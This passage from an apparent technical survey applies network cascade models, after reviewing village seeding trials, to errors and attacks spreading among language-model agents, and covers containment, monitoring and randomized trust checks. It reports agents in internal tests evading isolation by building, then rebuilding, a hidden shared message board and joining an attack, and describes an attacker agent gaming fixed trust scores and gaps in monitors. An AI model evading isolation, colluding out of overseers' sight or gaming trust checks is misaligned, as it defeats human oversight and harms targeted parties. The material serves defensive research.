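Kim, Hwong and colleagues (2015), in *Social network targeting to maximise population behaviour change*, promoted multivitamins and chlorine for drinking water among 5,773 people in 32 villages in Honduras. For each product, they assigned nine villages to each of three kinds of seed: random villagers, the villagers whom others named most often, and friends named by random villagers. Villagers redeemed 74.3% of the available vitamin tickets where the seeds were named friends, 66.2% where they were random villagers, and 61.0% where they were the most-named villagers. Seeding the most-named villagers did no better than random seeding for either product.

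That null result fits the earlier finding that choosing seeds by degree can waste them on overlapping audiences, although the trial doesn't show that overlap was the cause. With only nine villages per group, a few unusual villages could shift the comparison.

Airoldi and Christakis (2024), in *Induction of social contagion for diverse outcomes in structured experiments*, ran a much larger trial in Honduras, with 24,702 people in 176 villages. Selected households received 22 months of health education. They varied the share of households selected and whether these were chosen at random or were named friends, then measured 117 kinds of knowledge, attitudes and practices. Seeding named friends reduced the number of households needed to reach a given level of uptake across a village. Effects reached friends of friends. Knowledge spread more readily than behaviour, and things that were easy to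 adopt spread further. Counting the people who have heard the advice will therefore overestimate how many follow it.

In India, Abhijit Banerjee and three co-authors asked villagers who was good at spreading news. In one trial, the news was about a free raffle that people entered by phone, and in another it was about child vaccination. Both spread further from the people villagers had named than from randomly chosen seeds. Like seeding named friends, this method requires no map of the network.

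Two other trials used models of spread to choose the seeds. In one, Lori Beaman and three co-authors mapped the networks of 200 villages in Malawi and had two farmers in each village learn a new planting method. In some villages they chose the pair by simulating threshold models. Seeding central farmers led to more adoption, and the results were consistent with many farmers needing to learn from more than one person. If so, a useful method can fail to spread beyond its first users when the seeds are badly placed.

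Bryan Wilder and his co-authors enrolled 713 homeless youth in a large US city. In one group, an algorithm chose peer leaders to promote HIV prevention. In a second, the best-connected youth were the peer leaders, and a third group had no programme. Risky behaviour fell by a statistically significant amount only in the first group.

This is encouraging, but it doesn't by itself show that the algorithm did better than choosing people by degree. Suppose risk fell by 20 points in one group and 12 in another, with a standard error of 8 points each. Only the first fall is statistically significant, but the 8-point difference between them has a standard error of about 11 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

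### Advice that outlives the model

The models did not predict the exact size of spread accurately in these tests. On Digg, IC's prediction was off by a factor of ten, and the error could not have been detected from the greedy algorithm's output. An upper bound on the spread from a worst-case attack is more likely to hold. If repeated exposure adds less than IC assumes, and the probabilities for a single exposure are right, true spread can't exceed IC's prediction, so a bound computed under IC still holds. The bound fails if people reinforce one another's influence.

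The advice to avoid overlap also depends on this. The hubs H1 and H2 share the same 20 followers, and H3 has 15 others. The table gives the average number of followers that each pair of hubs activates when every edge has probability p.

| How followers respond | H1 and H2 | H1 and H3 |
|---|---|---|
| IC | 40p − 20p² | 35p |
| Only the first exposure counts, as on Digg | 20p | 35p |
| Two active neighbours are necessary and sufficient | 20 | 0 |

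If only the first exposure counts, spreading the seeds out is better than clustering them at every activation probability p. Under the independent cascade model, it is better when p is above 25%. If followers need two active neighbours, spreading the seeds out is the worst possible choice. A planner who doesn't know which case applies would learn more from a small trial that exposes some people to one seed and others to two than from a better algorithm.

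Seeds are easier to choose when cascades are shallow. If hardly anything spreads beyond a seed's direct followers and only the first exposure counts, spread is roughly the number of seeds plus p times the number of distinct followers. An error in p then changes the predicted total but not which seeds are best. If some followers are much easier to persuade than others, counting followers is no longer enough to choose the best seeds, so susceptibility can be worth measuring.

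## Cascades among AI agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model reads messages, calls tools and takes actions. Developers often assign several agents to one task. For example, one might plan, others write code and another review it. If one agent makes an error and the others build on it, the error can spread like a rumour.

Each agent is a node. An edge runs from u to v if v reads what u produces, through a message, shared memory or a tool. An agent is active once it relies on a particular error or an attacker has compromised it. Shared memory is best treated as its own node, with edges from every agent that writes to it and to every agent that reads it. This node can stay active after operators shut down the agent that wrote the error. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* that shared memory makes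 a failure much harder to roll back than in a single-agent system.

### Where agents differ from nodes

Under IC and LT, an active node stays active, but an AI agent can check a claim and drop it. Groups of agents may still recover slowly. In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) report that a consensus among agents was far harder to remove than to establish.

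In the same experiments, the number of peers needed to persuade an agent depended on how plausible the claim was, how reliable its source was, and the agent's disposition. An edge therefore has no single probability, so an estimate from one kind of claim may be wrong for another.

A more serious problem for a defender is that agents may fail together. Suppose three agents check a false claim and each accepts it 20% of the time. All three accept it in 0.8% of cases if their errors are independent, but in 20% if they run on the same base model and always make the same mistake. IC and LT don't capture this correlation because IC decides each activation attempt independently and LT draws each agent's threshold independently.

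Using different models doesn't necessarily keep agents from adopting an error. In *AIRLOCK*, Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026) gave a corrupted calendar entry to agents preparing meeting rooms. In every run of all six setups, including one that mixed two models, the agent that read the entry adopted the error. The agents had little reason to doubt the entry, so this is weaker evidence about claims that an agent could check.

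### Fitting a cascade model to agents

The closest test of IC is Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*. They planted an outdated notice in the instructions of one agent and recorded which others came to rely on it. Their model is

s_i(t + 1) = (1 − δ) · s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) · [1 − Π_j (1 − β · s_j(t))]

where s_i(t) is the chance that agent i relies on the error in round t, and the product runs over the agents that i reads. β is the chance that an active agent passes the error on in one round, and δ is the chance that an agent drops it. The expression in square brackets comes from IC, but here an active agent tries again in every round.

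Repeated attempts make activation much more likely. The fitted β was lowest, at 0.37, in teams where agents broadcast to one another, but a 37% chance per round becomes 90% over five rounds. The fitted δ never exceeded 2.5%, so agents rarely dropped the error. As in the 2001 word-of-mouth model, nearly everyone within reach eventually becomes active, so it is more useful to ask how soon they do than whether they will.

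The model's predictions were typically off by about 3 to 7 percentage points. The model was fitted to the average share of active agents over time, so this accuracy is weaker evidence that it can predict which agent will adopt the error next. In five of the six software frameworks tested, the error reached every agent, even in some teams with a reviewer.

In star networks, all messages pass through a central agent, or hub. An error that started at the hub reached every agent, while one that started at an outer agent, or leaf, infected only 10% of agents in one framework and 16% in the other.

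Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, told an agent that m of the k accounts it followed had shared a political post, and asked whether it would share the post too. They repeated each question 200 times to measure the response probabilities directly instead of inferring influence from a log. But covering every possible m for all 147 values of k takes over two million queries per post.

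Agents with more contacts needed a larger number of them, but a smaller percentage, to have shared a post before they became more likely than not to share it themselves. Agents with 20 contacts needed about 30% of them, or roughly 6, while agents with 152 contacts needed about 10%, or roughly 15. The content of the post mattered most when agents had few contacts. When one of their three contacts had shared, agents shared a post about gun rights 82% of the time and each of the other three posts at most 23% of the time.

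These measurements accurately predicted most cascades in networks of 1,000 agents. This accuracy is unsurprising because the agents had no memory and saw only the post and the two numbers. A simpler prediction that averaged over agents with different numbers of contacts often failed. On networks with large hubs, it predicted that almost any seed would start a large cascade, but 5.6% to 14.7% of agents had to be seeds before a cascade reached half the network. All the agents used one small model, Mistral 7B, so the results may not apply to stronger models.

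None of these experiments fits plain IC or LT. *Learning dynamics from online-offline systems of LLM agents* (2026) also finds that a simple two-parameter model captures how news spreads among agents, but that model too describes average behaviour. *The amplifier effect of artificial agents in social contagion* (2025) instead uses choice experiments to compare the adoption thresholds of agents and people.

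### One agent that won't change its mind

Agents that discuss a question may change their confidence gradually instead of switching from inactive to active. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, model this with a linear rule that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990:

b_i(t + 1) = γ · s_i + (1 − γ) · [α · b_i(t) + (1 − α) · Σ_j w_ij · b_j(t)]

Here b_i(t) is agent i's belief in some answer after round t, and s_i is its initial belief. γ measures how strongly the agent holds on to its initial belief, and α how strongly it holds on to its current one. The weight w_ij is the relative influence of neighbour j's belief on agent i, and each agent's weights sum to 1.

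In the experiments, four to eight agents answered multiple-choice questions over ten rounds. One agent had instructions to defend a wrong answer. The researchers used six language models and arranged the agents either in a star network or in one where every agent could talk to every other agent.

The linear rule explained 85% to 98% of the variation in the agents' stated beliefs, depending on the model and the type of question. When fitted to the first seven rounds of discussion, it explained 77% to 97% of the variation in the last three. Beliefs usually settle within ten rounds, so a forecast that repeated the beliefs from round 7 might also have done well.

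If the other agents have no attachment to their initial beliefs, a single agent that never changes its mind eventually persuades everyone connected to it, whatever its position in the network. Otherwise, its influence depends on its position. Let ψ be the weight that an agent ultimately gives to its neighbours rather than to its own initial belief. The table compares the measured results with the rule's predictions for ψ = 1/2 and equal attention to all neighbours.

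| Attacker's position | Agents misled, measured with 6 agents | Attacker's share of the final average belief, 6 agents | The same, 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub of a star | 65% | 58% | 51% |
| Fully connected network | 33% | 31% | 2% |
| Leaf of a star | 24% | 23% | 1% |

The first column counts agents that switched from a right answer to a wrong one, on questions the team got right without an attacker. The other columns measure something different, and the value of ψ is only an illustration, so the close match is partly luck. The experiment supports only the order of the three positions. The last column shows that adding agents doesn't solve the problem at the hub, because every leaf still gets input only from the hub.

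Abedini and colleagues tested three defences.

- Going from four agents to eight generally reduced the attacker's success, at the cost of more computing. It helped least when the attacker was the hub.
- Instructing honest agents to be more stubborn and persuasive also helped, but stubborn agents find it harder to agree, and one that is honestly mistaken does more damage. The smallest model barely benefited.
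- Telling agents how far to trust each neighbour, based on past accuracy, worked well against an attacker that always behaved the same way. It requires a central operator and a supply of questions with known answers.

### A channel nobody planned

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during internal cybersecurity tests. Zhan and colleagues summarize OpenAI's own report and the findings of an investigation published in August by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another but created a shared message board. OpenAI's monitoring detected the board, but its importance wasn't clear at the time, so the tests continued.

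OpenAI later halted the experiments and wiped the place where the agents had been communicating. Within two days, newly started agents built another board. About 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 joined the attack.

The intended network had no edges between these agents. The board connected every pair of them by a path of two edges, which made about 1.4 million ordered pairs. Removing the board cut all these paths, but only until the agents replaced it. Methods for choosing blockers assume that a removed edge stays removed. If agents can open new channels, a defender has to restrict their ability to do so as well as close the existing ones.

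The numbers don't show how much of the behaviour spread through the board. Agents with similar training and the same task may do the same thing without influencing one another. Measuring the board's effect would require comparing agents that could read it with otherwise identical agents that couldn't.

### Do the best seeds stay the same?

The greedy algorithm's guarantee still holds under the linear rule. A random walk that traces an agent's final belief backwards shows why. At each step, the walk stops with probability 1 − ψ and otherwise moves to a neighbour chosen according to the attention weights. It also stops if it reaches an attacker.

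If all attackers defend the same answer and nobody else initially believed it, an agent's final belief in that answer is the chance that its random walk reaches an attacker. The set of agents visited by the walk is therefore equivalent to an RR set, and choosing attackers is again a coverage problem. The greedy algorithm gets at least 63% of the largest possible effect on the average belief, as long as the weights are known and don't change during the discussion.

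The guarantee does not apply to the sharing experiments. An agent with ten contacts shared a post at most 1% of the time when two of them had shared it. Counting its earlier chance to respond, the probability that it had shared by then was at most about 2%. If each further contact added no more than the one before, all ten could raise the probability to at most 10%. But agents nearly always shared when all their contacts had, so later contacts must add more than earlier ones. For the gun-rights post and an agent with three contacts, the first contact already brings the probability to 82%, so later contacts add less than the first.

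When later contacts add more than earlier ones, placing seeds close together may work better. Banerjee and Moghaddas found that beliefs spread further on clustered networks than on random ones, which fits this idea, though they varied the network rather than the placement of seeds. Baumann and Starnini placed all their seeds at random. Nobody has yet shown in these experiments that an optimized seed set spreads further among agents than a random one.

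The case for random seeding is also weaker here. Under IC, a dozen random seeds can start a large cascade. In the sharing experiments on networks with large hubs, reaching half of the 1,000 agents took between 56 and 147 random seeds. A defender may therefore gain more from keeping the network map secret than it would under IC.

### Cutting off an error without stopping everything

Blocking the hub works well in a star network because it removes the only route between the leaves, but it also stops the team from working together. Even removing a leaf can strengthen an attacker. If a hub divides its attention equally among five leaves, one of them an attacker, removing an honest leaf raises the attacker's weight from 1/5 to 1/4. The LT guarantee for blocking assumes that the weight on a removed edge disappears, but here the hub redistributes it among the remaining leaves.

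Networks of agents are also so strongly connected that lowering the largest eigenvalue λ may be hopeless. In the model of Xie and colleagues, a small error grows if β · λ exceeds δ. Six fully linked agents have λ = 5. With the values fitted to the broadcasting teams, β · λ is 1.85, or 74 times δ, and removing one agent lowers λ only to 4. Checking claims is more promising, because it lowers β and raises δ. The researchers' own defence verifies claims before agents reuse them, and they report that it prevented final infection in at least 89% of runs. (The eigenvalue test can also miss a danger. In a one-way chain λ is 0, yet an error can still pass from the first agent to the last.)

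AIRLOCK, the system of Zhan and colleagues, treats containment as a graph-cut problem. It records which agents read which outputs. When an alert identifies a faulty output, AIRLOCK finds every running task that the output has reached. It then looks for the minimum-weight set of interventions that removes every path from those tasks to a protected action, such as a command to a device. An intervention may pause a task, hold back its messages or revoke a permission. AIRLOCK considers only interventions that can take effect in time.

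In general this is at least as hard as Set Cover, which asks for the fewest sets that together cover a list of items. In the reduction, each item becomes a separate path from the fault to a protected action, and each set becomes an intervention that cuts the paths of its items. The chosen interventions cut every path exactly when their sets cover every item. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a solution within a factor of (1 − ε) · ln n of the optimum, where n is the number of items. For 1,000 items, ln n is about 6.9.

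The problem becomes easy if each intervention affects only one agent or target, and any two interventions at the same place either don't overlap or are nested, as when pausing an agent also stops its messages. A standard maximum-flow calculation then finds the minimum-weight cut exactly. Because it accounts for all paths together, it avoids the error that greedy blocking makes under IC when two paths lead to the same node.

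The table compares responses to the same faults in small teams of agents, including two built into an existing framework.

| Response | Runs with no harmful action after the alert | Median share of healthy work kept |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel the faulty agent | 12 of 42 | 94% |
| Cancel all agents | 42 of 42 | 0% |
| AIRLOCK, pause everything the fault reached | 42 of 42 | 83% |
| AIRLOCK, cheapest cut | 42 of 42 | 100% |

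Cancelling only the faulty agent often failed because other agents had already read its output. In matched runs, the two AIRLOCK methods did not differ significantly in how much healthy work they kept. But when the fault spread very aggressively, pausing everything it had reached kept only 54% of healthy work, while the minimum cut kept all of it.

The minimum cut protects only what the defender has marked as protected. In a smart-home test with a late alert, it stopped all further wrong commands to a lamp, but users still received about 33 answers based on the faulty data. The experiments mostly gave AIRLOCK a correct alert, and it isn't designed for agents that deliberately evade it. The cut would also miss a path through an unrecorded channel like the one in the Hugging Face incident.

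### Noticing a cascade among agents

The greedy guarantee for placing monitors carries over most easily to AI agents. Its proof uses only the times at which a cascade reaches each node, so it holds whether agents follow IC, LT or some other rule. The defender still needs reliable monitors and records of past cascades that resemble future ones. If the monitors are agents with the same base model, they may miss the same errors, so a second opinion adds little.

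An operator can often record every agent, so choosing where to place monitors seems unnecessary. *CASPIAN* (Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues, 2026) uses such records to detect cascades as they form. For each pair of agents, it estimates how much one agent's activity helps predict the other's behaviour, beyond what the second agent's own history predicts. It makes separate estimates for messages, memory, tools and actions, then combines them into an influence matrix.

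The system tracks the matrix's two largest singular values, which measure the strength of the two main patterns of influence. It flags a possible cascade when total influence grows and the second value gets closer to the first. Before raising an alarm, it also checks for a path of sufficiently strong links through the network. It then identifies the agent where the cascade began, the one that amplified it most, and the one that carried it between parts of the network. The researchers report better accuracy than other detectors and less than 1% added delay.

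However, one agent's behavior can predict another's without influencing it. Two agents that share a base model and read the same document may behave alike without communicating, so a defender who isolates the supposed origin may achieve nothing. The method also starts from a list of which agents can influence which, and this list may omit unplanned channels.

Recording everything also becomes difficult as systems grow. When AIRLOCK's tests spread 63 agents over 63 simulated sites, the central log fell 52 to 91 seconds behind. Across the large tests, only 1 run in 22 had no harmful action after the alert. Choosing which agents to monitor first becomes useful again once the log can't keep up.

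### Random checks against an attacker who adapts

The strongest evidence for randomized defence among agents concerns when to check them. Abedini and colleagues tested a trust system that scored agents on ten warm-up questions and then left the scores unchanged. An attacker that answered those questions correctly gained trust and kept it while misleading the other agents. Another version also updated the scores on a random 20% of later questions. The table gives the share of honest agents misled.

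| Language model | No trust scores | Scores fixed after the warm-up | Scores also updated at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 49% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 22% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10% | 46% | 17% |

Random updates undid most of the damage from fixed scores. But for three of the five models, the attacker still did better than with no trust scores. It may be safer to use random updates without the warm-up, though the researchers report results for that version only against an attacker that doesn't adapt.

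Random timing helps for the same reason as in the two-hub game. If the operator checked every fifth question, an attacker who knew the schedule could answer those questions honestly and lie on the rest. With random checks, an attacker who lies ten times has an 89% chance of having at least one lie count against it. A single lie escapes 80% of the time, so random checks protect much less when the attacker cares about only one decision.

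These experiments don't test the two-hub game's strategy of randomly choosing which agents to harden. That strategy would require several targets of similar value and a choice the attacker can't observe. In a star network, the hub is worth far more than any other target, so always protecting it is likely to be close to the best plan.
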